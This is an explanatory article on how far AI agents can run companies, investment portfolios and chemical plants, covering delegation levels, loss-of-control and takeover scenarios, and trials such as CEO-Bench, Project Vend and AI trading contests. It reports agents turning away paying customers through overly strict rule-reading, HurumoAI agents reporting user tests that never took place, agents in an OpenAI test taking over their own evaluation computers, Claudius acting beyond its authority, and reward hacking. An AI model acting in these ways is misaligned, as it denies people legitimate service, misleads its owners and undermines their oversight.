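# AI in charge of companies, investments and chemical plants: how plausible it is and what it would mean for risk

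## What it means to hand a company, a fund or a plant to AI

Handing a company, an investment fund or a chemical plant to artificial intelligence (AI) means letting an AI system make decisions that a manager, an investor or an engineer would otherwise make, such as whom to hire, which bonds to sell or how thick to make a reactor wall. Writers on AI risk have argued since at least 2014 that machines will eventually do most of this work, and that people could then lose control of what happens.

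Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later co-invented a training technique behind ChatGPT and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, made an early version of the argument in a blog essay, *Three impacts of machine intelligence* (2014). He put the chance of human-level AI arriving in his lifetime at more than one in five and described the three effects he thought would matter most. Economic growth would speed up, probably at least tenfold. Human wages would fall, probably very far. Human values would no longer be the only thing shaping the future, because people find it harder to control events directly when machines do "nearly all productive work, including management, investment, and the design of new machines".

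He called this last effect the most speculative. He argued that very few goal-directed forces besides people shape the world, and that organisations come closest. PepsiCo, in his example, still answers to human interests because it consists of humans with a legal duty to serve other humans. An automated PepsiCo might remain profitable and useful while pursuing a goal that nobody finds worthwhile in itself. He imagined a minority of 7 billion people trying to manage the equivalent of 7 trillion knowledge workers, and later 70 trillion. Even if every living person took a share, each would have a thousand workers to manage, and later ten thousand. People could try to keep all the decisions about goals by relying on increasingly elaborate networks of assistants, but he expected AIs left to act on their own to outnumber and outperform those under close management. He thought regulation could prevent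 this at a lower cost than preventing fast growth or falling wages, but doubted that most people would care enough about who holds resources to do much about it.

AI Impacts' wiki entry *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk) sets out a five-step argument in which no machine rebels. It also records the obvious reply that people do not generally become disempowered by owning software far better than they are, even when it makes many "decisions" in carrying out their will. That reply works well for a chess engine or a route planner, where somebody decides what the software is for and notices when it goes wrong. It works less well for management, because those two tasks are a large part of what managers do.

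### Why these three jobs

Running a company means directing people and contracts, and managing a portfolio means directing capital. A chemical plant is an example of Christiano's "design of new machines", and a design error there can kill people.

The jobs also differ in how safe they are to hand over. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, lists the properties of a task that affect this. The two most relevant here are verifiability, meaning how difficult and costly it is to check the result, and reversibility, meaning how far the effects can be undone. Drafting an email is reversible, but sending it or executing a financial trade is not.

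Decisions about running a company are hard to verify. It may take years to see whether a reorganisation was wise, and people will still disagree about it. A fund's returns can be measured every day, but luck affects them so much that a good month proves little. A plant design can be changed while it is still a drawing, and independent engineers can redo the calculations. Once the plant holds hot solvent under pressure, an undersized relief valve may go unnoticed until there is an explosion.

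Ride-hailing and logistics firms have long delegated some management to software, which allocates tasks, sets performance measures and enforces rules on human workers. Tomašev and colleagues cite a growing literature that links such systems to stress and worse jobs.

### Agents, authority and four levels of delegation

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions through tools such as email, bank accounts, code or machinery. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) adds to its definition that the agent does this with little to no human oversight. That addition mixes what the system is with what people permit it to do, which should be kept separate. Delegated authority is the permission to make decisions that bind a company, spend money or change equipment.

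*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) shows that an agent's autonomy can change while its capability stays the same. The paper describes one agent at five levels of autonomy, with the same model, the same tools and the same request to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At the lowest level, the user plans the work and the agent suggests search terms. At a higher level, the agent plans and does the research while the user comments on drafts. The agent's developers set the level by choosing how often it has to involve the user. A limited agent that does sums all day unattended therefore has more autonomy than a very capable one that must ask before every step.

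*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the long history of such scales, including Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation for remotely operated undersea equipment and the car industry's levels for self-driving. Four levels are enough for companies, funds and plants.

| Level of delegation | Company | Fund | Plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI advises | It compares suppliers; a manager picks one and signs | It ranks bonds; the portfolio manager places the orders | It suggests a larger relief valve; an engineer redoes the calculation and changes the drawing |
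| It acts after approval | It negotiates a supply contract and signs once a director agrees | It prepares a list of trades and sends them to the market after the manager's yes | It writes new reactor settings, which take effect when an engineer accepts them |
| It acts within limits and humans review afterwards | It signs contracts up to $50,000; a manager reads the log every Friday | It trades all day under a cap on each holding; a risk officer checks the positions at the close | It moves the reactor temperature inside a fixed band; engineers go through the changes weekly |
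| It acts with no routine review | It hires, buys and sets prices; the owners see the yearly accounts | It chooses its holdings and sets its own caps; investors see the return | It redesigns a unit, orders the parts and restarts production |

Once an AI can act within limits instead of only after approval, people no longer review its decisions before they take effect. They find out afterwards, which is tolerable for a contract that the company can cancel but too late to prevent a release of toxic gas.

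Real arrangements mix the levels. One agent may sign small contracts alone and ask for approval on large ones, which is roughly what Feng and colleagues mean by the user as an "approver". Their highest level, with the user as an "observer", covers both agents that act within limits while someone actually checks what they do and agents that act with no routine review.

*Overlaying Governance* (2026) distinguishes four limits on an agent's authority. The authority can hold only under stated conditions, expire, be passed on to other agents only a set number of times, or require several people to agree. A fund could combine all four by letting an agent trade only euro bonds, until the end of the quarter, with no power to appoint a second agent, and with approval from two of three named managers for trades above a certain size.

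Written limits are not enough, because agents work from vague instructions. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) therefore focuses on whether agents use their authority as users expect, rather than on how much authority users transfer. A human manager told to "cut costs" also understands many expectations that nobody has written down.

### Three questions that people run together

Can AI do the job? Will anyone allow it to? And what follows if the AI is misaligned, or simply fails?

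The AI Impacts entry shows how easy it is to confuse the first two. It argues that AI systems will become much more competent than humans at making decisions, and that most decisions will "thus" probably go to them wherever competence matters. That inference may be right, but it needs its own evidence. A board could refuse to hand over control, for legal reasons or out of caution, long after an AI could run the company well. It could also hand over control too early. AI Impacts notes that the argument may also work if AI is cheaper or faster rather than better at thinking, and a board can give a cheap agent authority before the agent is competent enough to have it.

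According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, a severe loss of control requires AI systems with sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gives them the access and opportunity to do so. These conditions describe the worst scenarios, but an ordinary accident requires no harmful propensity and becomes more likely when the AI is less capable than its owner believes. In the near term, the most dangerous arrangement for a chemical plant may be an AI with wide authority and mediocre ability.

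### Misalignment, loss of control and catastrophe

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues something other than what its developers or owners intended. Economists have long studied the human version, the principal-agent problem, in which an owner hires a manager whose motives differ from the owner's. Tomašev and colleagues point out that an AI agent can cause similar trouble without a hidden agenda. One way is reward hacking, in which the system scores well on its trainers' or evaluators' measure without doing what they meant the measure to capture. For example, an agent that a fund rewards for steady monthly returns could learn to sell insurance against market crashes, which pays a little every month until a crash comes.

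Saying that an AI "pursues" something needs some care because, as Bengio and colleagues observe, scientists still largely do not know what coherent goals, if any, today's systems have. Most alignment research therefore concerns whether a system behaves as intended.

Loss of control is the most disputed of these terms. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that even writers who discuss it at length seldom define control. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it. If an automated purchasing system jams a food company's supply chain, the managers can no longer do what they set out to do, but the AI isn't in charge either. Control also depends on who holds it and at what level, so shareholders may lose control of one firm while the government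 keeps control of the economy.

This definition helps trace how things go wrong, but it is too broad to distinguish disasters from poor quarterly results. Chin and colleagues say that loss of control in their sense has existed for a long time. A narrower definition is more useful here. Humans have lost control when they can no longer correct, stop or replace AI systems that matter to them. This can be tested in any particular case, for example by asking whether a company would still run the day after its board dismissed the AI.

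Even in the narrow sense, loss of control comes in degrees. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, grades scenarios from the literature by severity and by how hard it would be to interrupt the harm. "Deviation" is harm that people can contain fairly easily. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard to contain, perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. Most failures of a single AI-run company would count as deviation.

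A catastrophe is harm on a scale that a society cannot readily absorb, such as mass death or the collapse of its food or power supply. It can happen without any loss of control over AI, as with the 1984 gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, which killed thousands of people. Conversely, *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) allows for cases in which people can never regain control but no extinction or catastrophe follows, although the result would probably be a worse future that people could not escape.

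### Accident, slow loss and takeover

An accident is a failure in which the AI isn't working against people, such as when a sensor drifts, the agent misreads it, and a reactor overheats. Stix and colleagues call these failures "pure malfunctions" and argue that some would occur even if researchers solved alignment completely.

In gradual disempowerment, people lose influence slowly, with no single moment of failure. Firms, public bodies and households each hand a little more over to AI because it does the job better or more cheaply, and in the end people have little say over the system as a whole. Christiano's 2014 essay describes something close to this, and he expected no sudden jumps. In a 2023 interview, *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him what a good future might look like. He still pictured groups of humans competing, with AI systems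 doing more and more of the moneymaking for them.

In a deliberate takeover, AI systems act to defeat the people who supervise them. Christiano has since shifted his emphasis towards this scenario. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he told an audience in November 2026 that there was a high risk of takeover within three years, such as AI overpowering governments and giving the orders that humans used to give. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that other experts consider such outcomes implausible, either because they think AI will never have the necessary capabilities or because they expect monitoring to catch the behaviour in time.

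The distinction affects which remedies work. An independent shutdown system protects a plant from a bad temperature reading, but it may fail against an AI agent that has learned to disable it. Neither case is much like that of an economy in which every handover to AI was legal and sensible.

### What agents can do in late 2026

Agents now operate web browsers and whole computers, often with broad access to their users' files and email, as Bengio and colleagues described in July 2026. A few act on a small scale without routine review, even earning money through cryptocurrency transfers to keep themselves running. These cases cast some doubt on the statement in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and autonomy scales, that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation.

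AI's abilities are uneven. In mathematics, AI drove a surge of results in October 2026 that, in Christiano's view, surpassed those of the previous decade. BetaKit reports that AI systems can carry out complex cyberattacks. But Bengio and colleagues found consistent gaps between agents' benchmark results and what they do reliably in real work. Agents sometimes take harmful actions, and fraudsters can hijack them with hidden instructions. Doubts about reliability and security are holding back adoption.

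Agents have also taken authority that nobody gave them. In an OpenAI test, a group of agents took over the computers running their own evaluation. Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, summarises Christiano's view that the episode followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take over fully.

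## AI as the manager of a company

A chief executive has to make sense of incomplete information, decide where the money goes, set prices, hire people, negotiate, and adapt as conditions change over months. By late 2026 the best AI agents can forecast a company's cash and analyse its customers well, but they have rarely made a profit in a real business. The evidence comes from one detailed simulation and a handful of small firms, most of which AI companies set up and reported on themselves.

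### A simulated software company

Researchers at Princeton University built CEO-Bench in 2026 to test most of these skills together. An agent takes over NovaMind, a fictional company that sells software subscriptions, with $1 million in cash and no customers, and runs it for 500 simulated days. According to The Decoder, the agent writes its own code to use 34 tools and a company database of 19 tables, so it can offer one customer a discount or move the advertising budget between groups of customers. If the cash balance falls below zero, the company is bankrupt and the run ends. Otherwise the score is the cash left on the last day.

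Tomorrow's cash equals today's cash plus today's subscription payments and revenue from advertisements inside the product, minus today's spending on servers, computing, customer support, product development, advertising and research. The job is hard because the company pays for advertising and development immediately, but the revenue arrives weeks later, if at all.

The agent also cannot see what customers want. Each customer has a private spending limit and expects higher quality at a higher price. On billing day, customers choose the plan that beats their expectations by the most, and cancel if no plan meets them. They remember bad service for some time, and unhappy customers damage the reputation that brings in new ones. A competitor keeps raising customers' expectations, partly by copying the agent's improvements. Improvements for one group of customers are harder to copy than general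 ones.

The researchers ran each of 16 models three times. These are some of the results from the latest version of their paper, but press reports used figures from an earlier version.

| Manager | Cash at the end of its best run | Bankruptcies in three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based program, no AI | $15,756,408 | not applicable |
| Claude Fable 5 | $12,630,078 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11,313,982 | 2 |
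| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2,399,209 | 1 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $365,346 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $75,126 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | $33,260 | 2 |
| GLM 5.1, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 | $0 | 3 each |

Only three models finished any run with more than the $1 million they started with, and 25 of the 48 runs ended in bankruptcy. An owner cannot choose the best of three runs in advance, so the bankruptcies matter at least as much as the top scores. GPT-5.6 Sol made more than $11 million in one run and went bankrupt at around day 190 in the other two.

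The score also rewards finishing with cash but no customers, which most owners would not want. In their best runs, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol won many customers early and then let the number fall to zero. Claude Fable 5 kept a smaller group of customers until the end.

A simple program that the researchers wrote for comparison beat all of the models, finishing with about 25% more cash than the best AI run. The program set its prices once, focused on one group of customers and spent a fixed amount on them every day. It added servers as usage grew and stopped optional spending when cash ran low. It did no market research and never negotiated.

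This result is bad for the agents, which had far more information and flexibility than the program but still missed a steady plan that worked. However, the comparison favored the program. The researchers tested 24 versions of it in the same simulated market they used for scoring, and reported the best one. They also gave it the most effective advertising channel for its customers, which the agents had to work out from sales records. The program could not take over an unfamiliar company, because it relies on what its designers already knew about this one. Its success does show that consistency mattered more than cleverness at NovaMind, as it does in many real businesses.

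Both the program and the agents earned under 1% of the $2.2 billion that the researchers estimate is possible. The researchers reached this rough estimate by calculating what the company would earn if it quickly won and kept every group of customers, then roughly halving that figure to allow for practical difficulties.

When the researchers shortened the simulation to 50 days, no model they tested finished with more cash than it started with, so long-term planning isn't the only difficulty. They also ran Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol inside Claude Code and Codex, the coding tools that Anthropic and OpenAI sell. Both models did worse there than in the researchers' own simple set-up, and took fewer actions per simulated day. The scores therefore depend on the software around a model as well as the model itself. The researchers did not test the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so the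 scores don't show how well those models would do.

### Real shops and small firms

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the best-known real trial, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, conducted the trial with Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company. The shop consisted of a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers. Andon Labs employees restocked the shelves for an hourly fee and secretly acted as the wholesaler.

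Claudius lost money. It found suppliers quickly and refused requests for dangerous items, but Anthropic's employees talked it into giving discounts and free products. It lost the most by buying many metal cubes and selling them for less than it had paid. For about a day, it also claimed to be human and promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

Anthropic's second report on *Project Vend* (December 2025) covers a longer phase with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. The business expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item and browse suppliers' websites, but a person still had to check its purchases. Anthropic attributed much of the improvement to procedures, such as requiring Claudius to research the price and delivery time before it answered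 a request for a new product. This led to higher prices and more realistic promises.

Anthropic also gave Claudius a boss, an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Seymour Cash approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them, tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits. Anthropic suspected that the business made money despite its chief executive. Both agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many of its weaknesses, so adding a manager did little to correct them.

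Anthropic then let *Wall Street Journal* reporters run the same test in their own offices, and the reporters tried hard to get free products. According to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, the agents started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin.

Andon Labs has gone further by letting AI agents run its own businesses. By August 2025 it had installed seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). The agents made all the business decisions, and staff helped with ordering and restocking for a fee when an agent asked. The company later opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, where an agent called Luna hired two full-time workers. Andon Labs itself employs them, guarantees their pay and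 gives them full legal protection, Fortune (2026) reported.

A café that Andon Labs runs in Sweden passed an inspection by the country's labour authorities but has lost money. ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation*, a short case summary, reports losses of $6,000 under Google's Gemini, which Andon Labs then replaced with a GPT model.

In 2025 the journalist Evan Ratliff founded HurumoAI, a startup in which AI agents held every job except his, and one of them was chief executive. He described it in *Wired* and in his podcast *Shell Game*. After about three months the agents had a working prototype of an app that wastes time online on its user's behalf. They also reported made-up progress, such as user tests that never took place. When Ratliff joked about a company outing, they exchanged more than 150 messages planning it, until they had used up the credit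 he had bought for them. They did little unless he prompted them, so he was still doing an important part of the manager's job.

Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* describes a much shorter trial with almost no supervision. The company gave an agent called Saul a computer, an email address, $350 and GutCheck, a live iPhone app with 61 users. It told Saul to grow the business as much as possible within 24 hours. Saul could not post on Reddit or set up advertisements on Apple's and Meta's platforms, partly because websites blocked it as a bot. It then arranged to pay 50 testers to install the app, with an incentive to buy it. Saul also sent unwanted emails to existing users. The app ended the trial with 66 users and no new revenue.

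Bottleneck Labs put the loss at $447 in its headline, but the balances it lists fall from $350.00 to $250.50. That is a loss of $99.50, exactly the price of the tester campaign. The smaller figure is safer to quote.

Skyfall AI has the most encouraging results, though it also has a product to sell. The San Francisco startup buys small online businesses and runs them with Steve, a network of AI agents. It had planned to spend up to $1 million on its first purchase. *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in November that one firm's monthly revenue had risen by 127.7%, while another's was still 3% below its level at purchase. Steve had run these two firms for just over two months, and the third was too new to judge. Skyfall AI described the second firm more favourably in its press release, saying its revenue had stabilised after five years of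 decline.

These figures measure revenue, not profit, and a small firm can double its revenue by gaining a few customers. Nobody knows how the firms would have done under an ordinary new owner. Steve also works under a human owner, who sets the direction and makes the most important decisions. Software checks each of Steve's actions against the owner's rules, then allows it, allows it and notifies the owner, asks the owner for approval, or blocks it. For example, an owner might allow refunds of up to $30 and require approval for anything larger. Steve therefore works at several of the levels of delegation described earlier, depending on the action.

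In late November, Andon Labs tested the newest models, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon, in *Make Me a Million-Bench*. Each model started five real businesses. According to Faisal's *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (2026), each business had $1,000, a bank account, a debit card, an email address and a website, and the models had to run the businesses without human help for 77 hours.

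All 15 businesses lost money, between $18 and $503 each. GPT-6.2 Astra lost the least, $89 on average, because it spent little on advertising, but it sold nothing. Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales, mostly of permit reports for builders and programmes for funerals, but spent so much on advertising that it lost $203 per business. Gemini 4 Neon made one sale and lost $256 on average. These losses exclude the cost of running the models.

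Three days is a very short time for a new business, and many good human founders would also have lost money. The ranking is hard to interpret because a model that did nothing would have won. The models' behavior is more informative than their results.

### How agents handle each part of the job

Some agents are good at reading business records. In CEO-Bench, the best advertising channel depends on the customer group. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 found the best channel more often than chance, while three weaker models did worse than chance. In the early weeks, when most models' companies were still in business, these two models also forecast the company's cash four weeks ahead much more accurately than the other models. Their code separated loyal customers from those likely to leave and tracked when payments would arrive.

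Information from people is harder to handle, because people lie. When Anthropic's staff voted on a name for the AI chief executive, one employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole part of the organisation had backed a colleague's suggestion. Claudius accepted this and eventually announced that the colleague, Mihir, was the new chief executive. Anthropic's team had to restore Seymour Cash to the role.

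The better agents in CEO-Bench also allocated money more precisely. Claude Fable 5 spent 88% of its development budget on improvements for particular customer groups, compared with 11% for Grok 4.20. Allocation was much weaker in the real businesses, where Claude Fable 5.2 kept paying for advertising clicks although it turned 1.7% of them into sales, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people.

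Claudius was poor at setting prices. It turned down an easy profit when a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online. It sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a fridge where employees could take one for free, and continued after a customer pointed this out. Better information about costs fixed much of this in the second phase. Saul had a different problem. In its last 12 hours, it changed the price of GutCheck six times and finally made the app free, which helps to gain users by a deadline but is a poor way to run a business.

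Very little is known about how well agents hire. CEO-Bench does not include staff, and neither Luna's choice of two workers nor the Swedish inspection shows whether an AI can pick good people and keep them. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius offered an employee $10 an hour to act as its security officer, although this was well below California's minimum wage and Claudius had no authority to employ anyone.

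Anthropic attributes its models' weakness in negotiation to their training to be helpful, which leads them to bargain like a friend who wants to be nice. An engineer asked Claudius to agree now on a price for a large quantity of onions in January. Seymour Cash praised the idea and proposed that the shop pay the difference if onions became more expensive. A colleague then explained that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

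More training in caution might not solve the problem, because agents can also be too cautious. GPT-6.2 Astra read a rule about delivery within 24 hours so strictly that it turned away paying customers, including one who wanted a Santa actor, even though an actor was available in time. It also refused to accept websites' terms of service on behalf of its businesses. A good manager knows which rules are strict and which leave room for judgement, but neither the friendly agent nor the cautious one knew the difference.

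The longest real trials have lasted months rather than years, so evidence on adapting over time comes mainly from CEO-Bench. Claude Fable 5 kept revising its plans until the end. Claude Opus 4.8 experimented early and became passive once it had built up cash, and Claude Opus 4.7 soon settled into spending less and waiting. Memory is part of the difficulty, because CEO-Bench keeps runs manageable by deleting the record of an agent's actions at the start of each simulated week, leaving only the notes the agent had written for itself. Claudius had similar trouble in its first month, when it announced that it would stop offering discount codes and then started offering them again within days.

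### How people compare

Few studies compare AI directly with human managers. The Princeton team compared its models with a program, not with people. In late 2025, Skyfall's founders tested people in a simulated amusement park that players run as a business. Stanciuc reported that the human players did several times better than the leading AI agents, though AI companies have released much stronger models since then.

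According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs also estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in a simulated year on Vending-Bench 2, its simulated vending business. Claude Opus 4.6, which took the lead in early 2026, averaged just over $8,000. Andon Labs calculated the $63,000 rather than measuring it with human players, and an average shopkeeper might earn far less.

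Real shopkeepers would have made few of Claudius's mistakes, but Claudius improved a great deal within a year, from losing money in one office to running shops in three cities.

### From a small shop to a large company

The chief executive of a large company spends much less time on prices and stock, and much more on people who want different things. Heads of divisions compete for budgets and present their figures in the best light. The employees who tricked Claudius did it for fun, over snacks and metal cubes. Experienced executives with careers at stake would be more persistent and harder to catch. An agent that can be fooled by an invented vote, as Claudius was, is not ready to decide which of two factories should close.

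Trust is another obstacle. Banks lend and employees move house partly because of what a chief executive promises, and they expect that person to suffer if the promise proves false. An AI has no savings or reputation to lose in the same way. At Andon Market, the company dealt with this by making itself the legal employer. "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone," it wrote, adding "For now." A large company could similarly have a human executive sign off on an AI's decisions, but that person would need to understand them.

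Regulators matter more as companies grow. CEO-Bench leaves out compliance, security and fundraising, partly to keep the simulation affordable. The onion contract did no damage because a colleague happened to know the law, but a bank or drug company faces many more rules and much larger penalties. Company law may also require a human in charge. Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, allows only humans to serve as directors.

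The hardest decisions for an AI to learn may be the rare ones, such as whether to buy a rival, recall a product or close a business that still makes money. These decisions have few precedents, each case is different, and the results take years to appear. An agent can run NovaMind's 500 days repeatedly, but a company usually gets only one chance at a merger. Human executives sometimes make these decisions badly for the same reason, and the case against leaving them to an AI is that nobody can yet tell whether it would do better.

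A large company would make some things easier, though, because it already has accountants, lawyers, records and approval procedures. Procedures were among the changes that helped Claudius most. Most of the trials asked an agent to be founder, salesperson, buyer and bookkeeper at once. In a large company, an agent could do a narrower job, and specialists could catch its mistakes.

Even after a month of losses, Anthropic concluded that AI middle managers were plausibly on the horizon. It argued that an AI needs only to match human performance at a lower cost, and that better tools and models would fix many of Claudius's failures. The second phase partly supports that prediction. Claude Fable 5's best run of NovaMind also cost about $265 in model fees for 500 days of decisions, far less than any human executive would charge. However, the losses a bad manager can cause matter far more than fees,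 and Claude Fable 5 bankrupted the company in one run out of three.

Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, makes a more radical case. He told Fortune that the real disruption will come from new companies with no human staff, which will undercut existing firms entirely. These new companies would not have to win over a board or persuade anyone to give up a job. They could start in markets where mistakes do little damage and grow only if they work, and many failures would not matter much if one company made money. This seems the most plausible route to an AI in charge of a large company, although all 15 businesses in Andon Labs' own test lost money. Skyfall is taking a related approach by buying firms that already have customers, and has set aside $2 million to acquire five more startups for Steve to run.

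## AI as the manager of an investment portfolio

Investing looks like an easier job to hand over than running a company. Most of the information is already digital, an order takes seconds, and anyone can work out a fund's value at the end of the day. Yet the most careful public tests have found no sign that traders built on language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, can beat the market. Proving that such a trader had skill would take years, but some owners have already begun to hand over their money.

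### From mandate to report

Managing a portfolio starts with a mandate, in which the owner sets out what the fund is for, what it may hold and which index it should beat. People still write these mandates. A pension scheme might give a manager $100 million to invest in large American companies and ask for a better return than the S&P 500, an index of about 500 of them.

The manager then forecasts which shares will do better than the index. Quantitative ("quant") funds used statistical models for much of this work long before language models existed. In the 2000s Miró Mitev's team at a European industrial company built a neural-network system to forecast energy demand, and the company later used a version of it to forecast prices and choose holdings for its pension fund. No human intervened at the point of decision, according to Institutional Investor's *Eighteen Months ago, I Wrote About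 How AI Agents Could Be Used*, whose author is an unpaid adviser to Mitev's current firm.

Language models can also read news and company filings and suggest trades that no programmer had in mind. Lumenai Investments' *Lumenai to Launch First Fully Agentic AI Hedge Fund* (2026) contrasts this with conventional quant funds, which use machine learning within fixed rules directed by people. In Lumenai's planned fund, agents would come up with ideas, evaluate them and manage their risk.

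The manager must next decide how much to put into each forecast, which is called position sizing. A textbook rule makes each stake proportional to the expected gain divided by the square of the share's volatility, the typical size of its price swings. If two shares have the same expected gain and one swings twice as much, it gets a quarter as much money as the other. Optimisation software has done this calculation for decades, but language-model agents can get it badly wrong. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) studied several hundred agents that traded mainly cryptocurrency contracts, mostly with pretend money. The typical position was five times the size of the money behind it, in both calm and volatile markets. The median result was a loss of 0.11% in the calmest sixth of cases and 0.98% in the most volatile sixth. Users' risk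 settings strongly influenced how much the agents borrowed, so the users share the blame.

Execution means buying or selling without moving the price too far. Trading firms automated this step long ago with programs that split a large order into many small ones. Mistakes can lose a lot of money very quickly, as they did at the broker Knight Capital in 2012.

Risk limits cap things such as the size of any one holding and the amount of borrowing. Ordinary software can reject orders that break a cap, which works better than asking the agent to be careful. Barton and colleagues' agents were supposed to calculate how far the price could move before the exchange closed their position by force. They did so 45% of the time when they opened a position, and then chose the same sizes as before. Forced closures were more common when they had done the calculation (5.8%) than when they had not (1.2%).

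Finally, the manager reports to the owner. Language models already draft such reports. In an ordinary fund an outside administrator values the holdings, so it would be harder for an investment agent to invent results than it was for the HurumoAI agents, which reported user tests that never took place.

### Who already lets AI decide

Most professional investors still use AI as an adviser. *From Research Assistant to Portfolio Manager*, in The Daily Upside, describes a Mercer survey in which 55% of asset managers said AI was part of the investment process in at least one of their strategies, and 91% planned to use more of it. Those answers don't show whether people or AI make the decisions. New hedge funds (private funds for wealthy and institutional investors) use many AI tools to screen companies and recommend trades, but Hedgeweek reports that human portfolio managers still have the final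 say.

Poesis, a hedge fund company in California, uses AI agents to pick 80 to 100 large American companies and decide when to buy and sell their shares, aiming to hold each for about three years. Its founders, Alex Popa and Charles Elkan, came from the fund manager Capital Group and from Goldman Sachs. When the agents see signs of a downturn, they bet against a share index to limit losses. Popa's team sets the limits and must approve trades before the AI makes them.

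The founders have invested their own money since August 2026 and plan to admit outside clients early in 2027, for a fee of 1% a year plus 20% of the profits. In October the portfolio lost 0.3% while the S&P 500 lost almost 1%. The Insider, summarising a Bloomberg report, also describes a week in which teams of agents ran two strategies with no human involvement. Both strategies stayed within their mandates. It is reassuring that the agents followed their instructions, but a week is far too short to judge whether they can invest well.

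People who place trades for an AI do not always have a real say in them. In 2024 the firm Intelligent Alpha planned an exchange-traded fund (ETF), a fund that investors can buy and sell like a share, in which a "committee" of language models would choose the holdings. Fortune (2024) reported that people would place the trades to prevent errors, but the firm's chief executive said the AI investors were really in charge.

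The company Ai Funds says that nobody approves the decisions of the AI agent that runs its ETF, which trades as HIAI. It calls the fund an entirely new category of investment because the agent makes the decisions itself, while in most "AI-powered" funds AI only suggests them. These claims come from the company, which sells the fund.

Small investors may be adopting AI trading agents fastest. Brokers such as Robinhood and Webull now let customers connect an agent that buys and sells on its own. Robinhood keeps the agent's money in a separate account and notifies the customer of every trade. Moomoo introduced the feature in April 2026, and its US chief executive estimates that agents could carry out about 20% of the broker's trading volume by the end of the year, according to a *Wall Street Journal* article in the Hindustan Times. The estimate covers only Moomoo, which sells the service.

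One of the article's examples is Colin Edsman, a hairdresser and stay-at-home father whose three Claude agents look for shares, check his positions and write a weekly report. Another is Dean Ahrens, aged 19, who turned $3,000 into $8,000 in a few months. Neither case is good evidence about the typical customer, because people who lose money using an agent are less likely to talk about it. These agents mostly act within limits, and customers review what the agents did only if they read the notifications.

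### How language-model traders have done

Contests and experiments in 2025 and 2026 used very different methods. *StockBench* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) replayed four months of trading from after the models were trained. *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) gave models live prices for both shares and Polymarket, a website where people bet on events. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduced FINSABER, a testing system that covers two decades.

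Alpha Arena, a contest organised by the startup Nof1, gave each AI model $10,000 to trade. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* lists the results of the first season, in cryptocurrency, and ThinkAdvisor (2026) covers the second, in technology shares. Fayaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran 200 agents on much newer models in *Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms*. Wang (2026) made the most effort to separate skill from other factors, in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*.

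| Test | Agents and period | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| StockBench, Chen and colleagues | 13 models, 20 US shares, March to June 2025, no trading costs | Equal amounts of all 20 shares: +0.4% | 8 of 13 did better, the best with +2.5% |
| LiveTradeBench, Yu and colleagues | 21 models, August to October 2025, no trading costs | No market index | Shares: all gained, by 1.8% to 6.3%. Polymarket: 17 of 21 lost |
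| Alpha Arena, first season, ForkLog | 6 models, real money, autumn 2025 | Starting balance | 4 of 6 lost; about 29% of the total gone |
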